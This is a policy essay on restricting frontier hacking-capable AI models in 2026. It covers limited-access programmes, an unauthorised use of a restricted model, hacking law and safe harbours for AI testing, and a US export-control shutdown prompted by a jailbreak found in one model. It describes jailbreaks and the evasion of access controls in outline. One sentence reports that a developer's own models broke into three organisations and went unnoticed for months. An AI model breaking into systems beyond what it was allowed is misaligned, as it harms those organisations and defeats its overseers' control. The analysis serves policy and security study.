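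Slow repairs also reduce the value of good containment. If maintainers could fix most flaws within a month, each week without a leak would greatly reduce what an attacker could do. Money for maintainers and for checking reports would therefore make the restriction more useful.

### Whether restriction helps defenders or only some of them

By June, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview through Glasswing, while millions of others also had software to defend. In August, the security company Liverton Security noted concerns about who had been given access and warned that Glasswing does not remove the flaws in the systems most organisations use.

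Anthropic replies that those organisations benefit indirectly. A small hospital runs the same browsers and operating systems as a bank, so when Mozilla repairs Firefox, the hospital is safer too if it installs the update. This is a good answer for widely used software, but it does not cover a booking system that a local contractor wrote for the hospital, because no Glasswing partner has any reason to scan it. The hospital could scan that system with a public model, and Anthropic says such models can find many flaws, though they miss the most sophisticated ones.

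Giving thousands of organisations like the hospital full access would have made a leak nearly certain. A product that returns only suggested patches would suit them better.

Open-weight models give smaller defenders another option. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated because attackers such as ransomware crews can change their tactics in a week, faster than defenders such as hospitals can adapt.

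The patching figures support Papadatos. Maintainers who had detailed reports still left most flaws unpatched for months, and an attacker needs only one. Hugging Face is also unusual in employing many people who know how to run such a model. But once an ability has spread, attackers have it anyway, so keeping it from defenders makes no sense.

Z.ai restricted access for a much shorter time. It shared GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but published them only 11 days after the announcement. Anthropic had found in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that average presumably covered only flaws that maintainers had already fixed. The delay may have helped Z.ai test its safeguards, but it gave defenders almost no time to fix flaws.

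Fort worried instead that Anthropic's approach would concentrate an important defensive ability behind one company's interface. Anthropic chose which firms got access and did not name most of them. Its launch partners included two large security companies, which could use Mythos Preview to improve their products while smaller competitors could not. Fort works for one such competitor, but the complaint is reasonable. Any real restriction required some selection, and the selection is easier to justify because the exclusivity was brief. OpenAI offered a comparable model within weeks, and since October individual researchers have been able to apply to Anthropic for access to its Mythos models. A restriction lasting several years would require a much better answer to the question of who chooses which firms get access.

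The head start may also have mattered less than Anthropic feared. By 6 October, six weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models, and it does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no logs with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model wrote an exploit. Six weeks is also a short time to notice a careful intruder. Anthropic took months to discover that its own models had broken into three organisations, even though it had complete records of what they did.

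## How the law treats intruders who mean no harm

Using a restricted model without permission can be a crime even if the user does no damage and intends none. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who knowingly enter a computer without permission. Good intentions are no defence, though they can influence whether prosecutors bring charges and what sentence a judge imposes.

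### What the Act covers

The offence most likely to apply to a curious intruder is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access they have. The Act covers practically every computer connected to the internet.

Motive affects the maximum sentence, which for a first offence is normally one year in prison but rises to five if the intruder wanted financial gain, was furthering another crime, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. A hobbyist who only wanted to try a new model would probably face the lower maximum, unless prosecutors could value the model's output at more than $5,000.

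A separate offence covers people who use unauthorised access to commit fraud. Under the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, it does not apply if the intruder was after only the use of the computer and that use was worth no more than $5,000 in a year. Mythos Preview costs $125 per million tokens of output, so $5,000 would buy 40 million. If a simple website took 20,000 tokens, the April group could have built about 2,000 before reaching the limit, ignoring the smaller cost of its prompts. A prosecutor could argue that the answers were valuable in themselves, so the group obtained more than computer time. This argument would be easier to make about a working exploit than about a simple website.

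### Van Buren and the closed gate

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login to a police database of licence plates and had been trained not to use it for personal purposes. An acquaintance who was secretly working with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to look up a plate, and he did. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

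In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed that conviction by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the Act calls for a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it. An employee breaks this law by using a work computer to get into a folder that is off limits, but not by opening a permitted folder for a bad reason. Van Buren had access to the licence-plate database, so his corrupt motive did not make the search a crime under the Act.

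The majority relied mainly on the Act's definition of exceeding authorised access, which does not mention purpose. An earlier version did, until Congress removed the reference in 1986. Barrett also warned that the government's reading would make it a crime to read the news on a work computer against the employer's rules. The three dissenters drew on property law, in which permission to use something usually depends on the circumstances.

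The test does not depend on motive. Under it, a court cleared an officer who took money, but a curious hobbyist who got into a system that was closed to them would not be cleared.

In a footnote, the justices left open whether only technical limits can close a gate or whether contracts and policies can too. Orin Kerr, a law professor who had urged the court to count only technical limits, welcomed the ruling in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021) but conceded that it "doesn't answer everything". The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* notes that lower courts could still decide that a website's terms of service, or a letter telling someone to stay away, closes a gate. Its author expects those courts to read the test narrowly.

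### Auernheimer and the guessed addresses

The test is harder to apply when somebody guesses a web address, because the owner may not have put up a gate. In 2010 the telephone company AT&T ran a website where iPad owners registered for mobile data. To save them typing, its servers filled in a customer's email address whenever the web address contained the serial number of that customer's SIM card. Daniel Spitler noticed that changing one digit of the number brought up somebody else's email address. He wrote a program to try one number after another, and Andrew Auernheimer helped him improve it. Between 5 and 8 June the program collected 114,000 email addresses.

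While the program was still running, Auernheimer emailed journalists about it. Some of them told AT&T, which fixed the flaw immediately. He gave the full list of email addresses to a reporter at the website Gawker, which published images of only a few, with parts blacked out. Auernheimer maintained that he had performed a public service. In 2012, a New Jersey jury convicted him of identity fraud and of conspiring to violate the Act, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months. Prosecutors had raised the maximum penalty under the Act from one year to five by alleging that he had acted to further a violation of New Jersey's own hacking law.

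Auernheimer left prison in April 2014 because an appeals court had ruled that prosecutors tried him in the wrong place, according to ABA Journal's *3rd Circuit frees email hacker 'weev'*. The Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (2014) notes that he was in Arkansas at the time, Spitler was in California, and the servers were in Texas and Georgia. The judges ruled only on where he could be tried, not on whether collecting the addresses was a crime or whether a public service could excuse it.

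In a footnote on New Jersey's law, the judges did observe that prosecutors had offered no evidence that the program got past a password or any other technical barrier. The footnote suggests some sympathy for Auernheimer, but it does not bind later courts. AT&T's registration page was also meant to respond only to iPad browsers, so Spitler had disguised his browser as one. It is still unsettled whether such a weak check counts as a technical barrier.

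The scale of the collection also weakened the claim that it was a public service. Spitler had already retrieved several strangers' addresses by hand, which was enough to prove the flaw existed.

### When American prosecutors should decline a case

Since May 2022, the Department of Justice's charging policy, *9-48.000*, has limited the cases that federal prosecutors may bring under the Act. The Department still cited it among prosecutors' obligations in July 2025.

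Under the policy, prosecutors can generally charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if the system's operator has divided it into areas through code or configuration. Breaking a website's terms of service is not enough. There is a narrow exception for contracts or workplace rules that ban a person from a particular area in all circumstances. The defendant must also have known the facts that made the access unauthorised. A technical barrier can help to prove that knowledge even if it failed to keep the defendant out.

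Prosecutors should also decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing good-faith security research and meant to. This has three conditions:

- The person accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw.
- They worked in a way designed to avoid harming anyone.
- They used what they learned mainly to make such systems, or the people who use them, safer.

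The word "solely" excludes someone who broke in to try a new model and later realised that the break-in had exposed a weakness. When it announced the policy, the Department of Justice warned that claiming to do research is "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith.

The policy instructs prosecutors, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) complained that it does nothing about private lawsuits or state hacking laws, and that some of those laws are broader than the federal one. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* cautioned that it does not guarantee researchers protection from liability.

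### A contractor and a friend

Nobody has reported charges over the April access to Mythos Preview, so the analysis below covers how American law might apply to it. Accounts of the access conflict, and some of the differences affect the analysis.

The contractor had permission to use some of Anthropic's models through a vendor. If the system accepted the contractor's account for Mythos Preview without a further check, the contractor could argue, like Van Buren, that the gate was open. A contract limiting the work to other models might not have closed it. Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic had announced the model was restricted, and that not publishing its location was an attempt, however weak, to keep people out. Anthropic's August disclosure would help prosecutors if it describes the same people, because exploiting a flaw to obtain an API key looks much more like getting past a closed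 gate.

A friend who used the contractor's account would be in a worse legal position. Neither Anthropic nor the vendor had given the friend permission, and the contractor almost certainly had no authority to give it. In 2016 a federal appeals court in California upheld the conviction of David Nosal, a former recruiter whose associates had used a current employee's login to get into the firm's database. The employee had agreed to lend it, but the firm had withdrawn the associates' own access. Nosal's case was less favourable than a hobbyist's would be, because he was setting up a competing business, but the court's reasoning did not depend on that.

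| | Contractor | Friend |
|---|---|---|
| Permission from Anthropic or the vendor | For some models | None |
| Was there a closed gate? | Unclear without knowing how the vendor's system worked | Probably, because the system required a login |
| Best defence | The account could already reach the model | The friend believed the contractor was allowed to share it |
| Likely position | Arguable, but weak if the contractor exploited a flaw | Probably guilty if the friend knew the access was forbidden |

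Prosecutors would probably have little trouble proving knowledge. Under the 2022 policy, a defendant's own statements and behaviour can show it, and Bloomberg's source admitted that the group had tried to avoid detection. The contractor could also be guilty of helping the friend, even if a court found the contractor's own use lawful.

The friend and the contractor could both argue that they obtained no information from the computer, because the model wrote its answers on request and nobody had stored them there. This defence is probably weak for the friend, since the answers still came from a computer he or she had no right to use. It may be stronger for the contractor, because the Act defines exceeding authorised access in terms of information "in the computer".

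Several of the policy's other factors would favour prosecution, including the sensitivity of the system, a possible risk to national security and any abuse of a position of trust. A prosecutor might still decide that a few websites did not justify a trial. Anthropic could sue instead, as Microsoft did over its stolen keys. But the Supreme Court wrote in *Van Buren* that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harm. Anthropic might recover the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing the flaw, but would struggle to recover anything for embarrassment.

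### Britain's law and its planned reform

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence by trying to access a program or data while knowing that they have no authority to. The maximum sentence is two years, and the Act has no defence for well-meaning research.

The contractor might have a weaker defence in Britain than in the United States. In 1999 Britain's highest court considered an American Express employee who could open any customer's account on her computer but had permission to open only those assigned to her. The judges ruled that opening the others was unauthorised, so an employer's instructions can limit a person's authority even when the software allows the access.

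Section 3ZA creates a more serious offence for unauthorised acts that cause serious damage, or a significant risk of it, if the intruder intended that damage or was reckless about it. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reported the second conviction under this section. In July a London court sentenced Owen Flowers, 19, and Thalha Jubair, 20, to five and a half years each for an attack on the capital's transport authority that caused an estimated £29 million in damage. The first person convicted, Hasaan Arshad, was an intern at the British intelligence agency GCHQ who took top-secret files home and told the court he had done it out of curiosity. He received six years for the computer offence. Someone who only tried out a restricted model would be unlikely to face this charge, but someone who took a copy of its weights home might, whatever their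 reason.

In May 2026 the government announced that it would reform the Act through a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. Campaigners had long argued that the Act criminalises ordinary defensive work, most recently in the CyberUp Campaign's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026). In February two MPs proposed amending another bill to require a review of the Act, but they withdrew their amendments after ministers gave assurances, the CyberUp Campaign reported.

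The UK government promised to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals", as quoted in DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). The Record's news story *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing people briefed on the plans, describes a much less generous legal defence, limited to scanning systems that face the internet. It would cover only British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people in the industry hold. They would have to do the work personally and stop as soon as they found a flaw.

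The proposed defence would not protect even a careful researcher who guessed the location of a restricted model and sent one harmless prompt to see whether it answered. The prompt goes beyond scanning, so the researcher would have had to stop before sending it to be protected. But without that prompt, the developer might not believe the researcher's report. The government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal.

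The reform would also give the police a new power, the Cybercrime Risk Order, due in late 2027 or early 2028. A court could restrict what a suspected hacker does, possibly before there is enough evidence to prosecute, and anyone who broke the conditions could go to prison. Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency told Poireault that existing orders do not apply to under-18s or to some lesser computer offences. An order might be a milder response than a trial for a teenage hobbyist, but it could also restrict someone whom no court has found guilty. Adam Pilton, a security consultant, doubted that the orders would work, because the people subject to them would be skilled enough to hide their activity from most officers.

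### Belgium's statutory protection

Belgium's 2024 cybersecurity law protects well-meaning hackers, whatever their nationality or qualifications. Someone who breaks into a system to find a vulnerability commits no hacking offence if they meet certain conditions. They must not intend to defraud or cause harm, and must do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw. They must notify both the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours, and send a full report within 72. They may not publish the flaw without the centre's consent.

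If Belgian law applied, a researcher who sent a restricted model a single prompt and reported it the same day could probably meet these conditions. The April group could not have met them, because it kept using the model for two weeks.

British industry figures, who want looser rules themselves, told The Record that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States all have less restrictive rules than Britain, and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. The absence of complaints is not strong evidence, but it counts somewhat against the fear that criminals would hide behind such a defence, since a criminal is unlikely to have notified the victim within a day.

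### Safe harbours for testing AI

These laws and policies deal with security flaws. Much useful testing of AI looks for other problems, such as dangerous advice or unfair treatment of people, and can break a developer's terms of use without any hacking. A researcher who breaks those terms risks a lawsuit, but is more likely to lose their account.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues proposed that developers offer researchers two kinds of protection, or safe harbour. The legal kind is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the usual rules for disclosing flaws. The technical kind protects researchers from account suspension, for example by letting an independent body such as a university approve them in advance or giving them a fair appeal. Longpre and his colleagues wanted outsiders involved because a developer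 that chooses its own testers can favour those least likely to embarrass it.

HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay researchers to find flaws, published standard terms for AI testing in January 2026. A developer that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to waive any terms of service that would forbid it. The developer also promises to support researchers if a third party sues them over the work. HackerOne's business depends on companies inviting such research, so it gains if more developers adopt the terms.

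A developer that promises to treat research as authorised can make some of it lawful without waiting for a legislature, because American and British law both depend on permission, which the owner of a system can give. But the developer can give permission only for systems it controls. The April access ran through a vendor's environment, so Anthropic's promise alone might not have protected a researcher who tested the same route.

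Neither proposal would require a developer to give everyone access to its restricted model. A researcher testing whether Mythos 5's safeguards withstand jailbreaks may need to send hundreds of prompts, some of them dangerous, and should do so from an approved account.

### Separating researchers from people who wanted access

Legal protection encourages intruders to report the flaws they find, which matters because a developer's own staff won't find every weakness in a vendor's systems. Intruders who expect prosecution have good reason to say nothing, which leaves the route they used open to people who mean harm. Bloomberg's source asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal, and the same fear may have discouraged the group from contacting Anthropic.

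The argument against legal protection is that it could excuse people who simply wanted to use the model. Someone could use it for months, claim to be doing research once caught, and go unpunished. If enough people expected this to work, a safe harbour would lead to more intrusions, and some of the intruders would be careless or dishonest. The risk is greater for a restricted model than for most websites because the chance to use the model is itself a reason to break in.

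The best answer is to make protection depend on conduct, since a claim of good intent proves so little. Some kinds of conduct are also much easier to check than others:

| Conduct | What a researcher would do | How a developer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt reporting | Notify the developer within a day of getting in | The date of the report against the first request in the logs |
| Minimal use | Send one or two harmless prompts | The number and content of the requests |
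| No sharing | Keep the route and any login private | Partly, from the locations and devices in the logs |
| Deletion | Remove saved answers and credentials after reporting | Hardly at all, because copies are easy to hide |

Deletion is still worth requiring because it reduces the risk that somebody else steals the material, and anyone who falsely claims to have deleted it would lose the protection if copies turned up. But researchers should delete the material only after the developer has received the evidence, since they may otherwise be unable to show how they gained access. Demanding money in return for silence should end the protection.

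A strict deadline gives someone who has already used a model for two weeks no legal reason to come forward, because they can no longer qualify. Prosecutors and developers could address this by treating a late report more leniently than silence, without excusing the earlier use. Under that approach, the contractor in April might have faced a lesser charge, or only lost their job, by telling Anthropic on the tenth day. This leniency should end once the developer has discovered the intrusion, because a confession then reveals much less.

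## The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order restricted the company in advance, whereas hacking laws punish intruders after they get in. Within hours Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer. This was the first time the US had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

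### A voluntary scheme and an uneasy release

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the scheme covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer could then give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before releasing it to trusted partners, and could choose those partners with officials. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also specified that nothing in this part of it authorised mandatory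 licensing of new AI models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, before the scheme existed. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected. CEPA, a think tank, noted that both the US and Britain had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

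Some officials were already losing trust in Anthropic. The Washington Post reported that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then told it of about 50 more (cited in Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). One was a South Korean telephone company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

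### From a phone call to a shutdown

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. White House officials had suggested he speak to Bessent after he mentioned the jailbreak on a call about something else. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want Fable 5 withdrawn. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

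The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company received. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

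Anthropic did not comply, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, the company needed a licence to send the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had switched off both models by about 10 p.m.

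### Licences and deemed exports

Export controls normally restrict what companies send abroad. An American company must get a licence from the Commerce Department before each export of certain goods, software or technical information. The department can also write privately to one company and require a licence for something that did not need one before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter was much broader, covering every country and every foreigner.

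The controls covered foreigners inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If an engineer in California shows a Canadian colleague the controlled design of a chip, the law treats this as exporting the design to Canada, even though the design has not left the country. The rule does not apply to colleagues who are American citizens or permanent residents.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick called this risk unacceptable in his letter, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but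 he did not set out the evidence for it.

The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but not the weights or source code. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

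The government could reply that a user can distil a model from its answers, so access eventually gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this weak, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. The government could also reply that some answers are themselves controlled information, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this arguable, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers. A ban on all access would therefore be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers.

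On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether they were lawful. Commerce would probably have had trouble defending the controls, judging by the published arguments.

### Why Anthropic closed the models to everyone

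Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An IP address suggests where someone is and a payment card suggests where they bank, but neither establishes their nationality. Even an accurate check would have left the company exposed to the penalties Lutnick had threatened for failing to comply. If Fable 5 had 20 million foreign users and a check stopped 99.9% of them, 20,000 would still have got through.

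Many people also use a model without an account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that a foreign employee might reach a controlled model through a sales or programming tool that calls the model in the background. Anthropic would see only the tool's requests.

These problems were smaller for Mythos 5, whose users all worked for organisations that Anthropic had approved by name. But those organisations and Anthropic itself also employ foreigners. On the night of the order, Albergotti (2026) pointed out in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the leading developers employ so many foreigners that applying the same restriction to all those developers could make it illegal to build such models.

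Some Glasswing members kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Techzine reported that Dragos, which protects industrial systems, had confirmed it still had access. Techzine also listed Cisco, JPMorganChase and Amazon's cloud business as participants in the programme. But the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had invited to join, learned that it could no longer have access. Lutnick's letter referred to "the Mythos or Fable models", and participants were at first unsure whether that included Mythos Preview.

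Oddly, the public lost Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking, while some companies kept Mythos Preview, which did not block hacking requests. Leaving those companies with access was defensible because Anthropic had vetted them, but it meant that the order did not remove the most dangerous ability from use.

### The suspected China-linked access

The day after the order, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that suspected access to Mythos by a China-linked group may have been another reason for it. Semafor had a single anonymous source for this, and it was unclear which group was involved, how it had got in and how the White House had found out.

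An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. The report could still be true, since officials may have wanted to protect an intelligence source. But if officials did believe a hostile group was using Mythos, not telling Anthropic would have made it harder for the company to cut off that group's access.

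The suspicion may have grown out of the dispute over SK Telecom, the South Korean company. Tom's Hardware reported that the White House had Anthropic withdraw SK Telecom's access days before the order. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had acted quickly when the government asked it to cut off a global telecommunications firm. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it with China. If SK Telecom was the "China-linked group", its access was authorised and had already ended, so the order was not needed to stop it. No public evidence shows whether Semafor's source meant SK Telecom.

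Some later accounts made the claim more specific. Nolan wrote that officials suspected the group had used the jailbreak Amazon found, although Albergotti's original report said only that the group had accessed Mythos by unknown means. Lutnick's letter described a risk that the models could reach foreign intelligence services but did not allege that they had. The only source for the claim is therefore still one anonymous person.

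### Whether Amazon had found something serious

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks accused the company of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A senior official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

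Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence. It also argued that no leading developer could release a new model if every such finding led to a recall.

Anthropic then tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic named could also write such code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

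Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and Amazon's report is not public. The closest thing to an outside check comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security and read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She also signed an open letter against the order, so she was not neutral.

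Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised the letter. It had over 40 signatures by the evening of Sunday 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and 126 when SC Media counted. The signatories wrote that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, objected that the letter contradicted itself. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat.

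Korman and Ottenheimer have a point. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at building full exploits, so it was uniquely good at this, at least in June. But the letter is right that many other models already gave the kind of help Amazon appears to have found. The government's alarm would have been justified if a jailbreak had given access to the ability to build full exploits.

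Later events partly support Sacks's charge that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique, so a fix was possible. But it announced the classifier more than two weeks later, and nobody could have built it in the 90 minutes that Anthropic said it received. The company could have paused Fable 5 that afternoon while it investigated, since it had shown by evening that it could pause the model. Given what it knew about the jailbreak, Anthropic reasonably judged that the danger did not require a pause, but it misjudged how the government would respond.

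### How access came back

Talks in Washington reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. According to press accounts relayed by Herrera and Nolan, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

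| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Approved Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Over 100 US companies and agencies, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From 1 July | The public | The same US organisations, with others awaiting approval |

The figure of over 100 comes from Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government did not publish formal conditions for lifting the controls. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with officials on standards and releases, and on 30 June the company announced what it had done and promised:

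- It had trained the new classifier, which it let government researchers test.
- It would give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models.
- It would notify the government quickly of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help write a voluntary standard for the industry, along with a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

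Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department had shut down a model whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly. The promises of early access and information may have mattered more to officials than the new classifier.

### What the shutdown cost defenders

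The open letter probably overstated the immediate harm to security work. Fable 5 already passed most hacking requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout, so a hospital's security team asking for help with a vulnerability could get much the same answer on 13 June as on 11 June. Stamos himself told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole of the Linux operating system and ask it to find all the security bugs.

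The loss of Mythos 5 was more serious than the loss of Fable 5, since defenders could use its full abilities. But its users had only had access for three days, and those who kept Mythos Preview had a close substitute. Fixing flaws was also a bigger obstacle for defenders than finding them, because maintainers of open-source software already had a large backlog of reported flaws.

Foreign defenders fared worse, as they were not on the list of 26 June and the European agency lost its promised place in Glasswing. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5 when "a foreign government" switched it off. Politicians in France and Britain argued that their countries should stop depending on American models. If they do, more developers, answering to more governments, will eventually have models like Mythos 5, and what those models can do will be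 harder to contain.

### A fast order with few checks

The order showed that a government can quickly cut off public access to a hosted model. Bessent heard from Jassy on Thursday, and by Friday night nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. That speed would have been valuable if outsiders had been using Fable 5 to attack power grids.

The order was much broader than Lutnick's stated concern, which was military intelligence services in a few countries. Anthropic already barred access from China, and the order extended the restriction to ordinary users in places such as Canada and, in practice, the United States. The 26 June list came closer to Lutnick's concern, at least for Mythos 5, because an official could check each organisation without knowing the nationality of everyone in it. The government had already reviewed a list of 111 such organisations, so it could have started with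 that list.

The government also applied a standard to Anthropic alone. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not exceed the bar set by Mythos. Yet GPT-5.5 had scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the AI Security Institute's expert hacking tasks, and OpenAI received no such order. Anthropic was suing the Defense Department at the time, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Sacks denied that the controls were connected to the lawsuit. Without published evidence or a common test, outsiders cannot tell whether he was right.

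On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress raised these problems with Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had seen it and had time to respond, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would get the controls lifted. They also asked whether the department had carried out the public notice and consultation that the law on emerging technologies requires.

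Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, answered part of this at a hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported him as saying that no other department had reviewed the letter and that a letter of this kind didn't require such a review. He denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it came from an evaluation of the risks. When asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, he replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal".

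That answer undermines the promise of 2 June. Strictly speaking, Trump's order ruled out mandatory licensing only under its own section on AI releases and didn't change the Commerce Department's other powers. But a developer that has watched Anthropic lose two products in an evening will not regard early government access as optional. One person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, but the government blocked its products without such a process.

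A real emergency can justify acting before explaining. An order with no end date, no stated test for lifting it and no independent review is harder to justify, especially when other public models already gave the help it was meant to prevent.

### Why the order could not recall stolen weights

Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic controlled the models, had an address in the United States and feared penalties. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights would have none of these reasons to comply. If a thief had copied the weights on 9 June, the order of 12 June would not have cut off the thief or anyone the thief had shared them with, although it would have cut off everyone else.

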